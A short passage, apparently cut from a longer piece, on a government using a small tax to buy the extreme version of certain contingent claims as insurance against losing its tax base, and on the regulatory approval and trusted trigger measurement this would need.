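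A government could use a small tax today to buy the extreme version of these claims for everyone. This would protect the government if its tax base disappeared, while borrowing and ordinary taxes would cover milder cases. Regulators would first have to let banks sell the claims, and investors would have to trust whoever measured the event that triggered payment.
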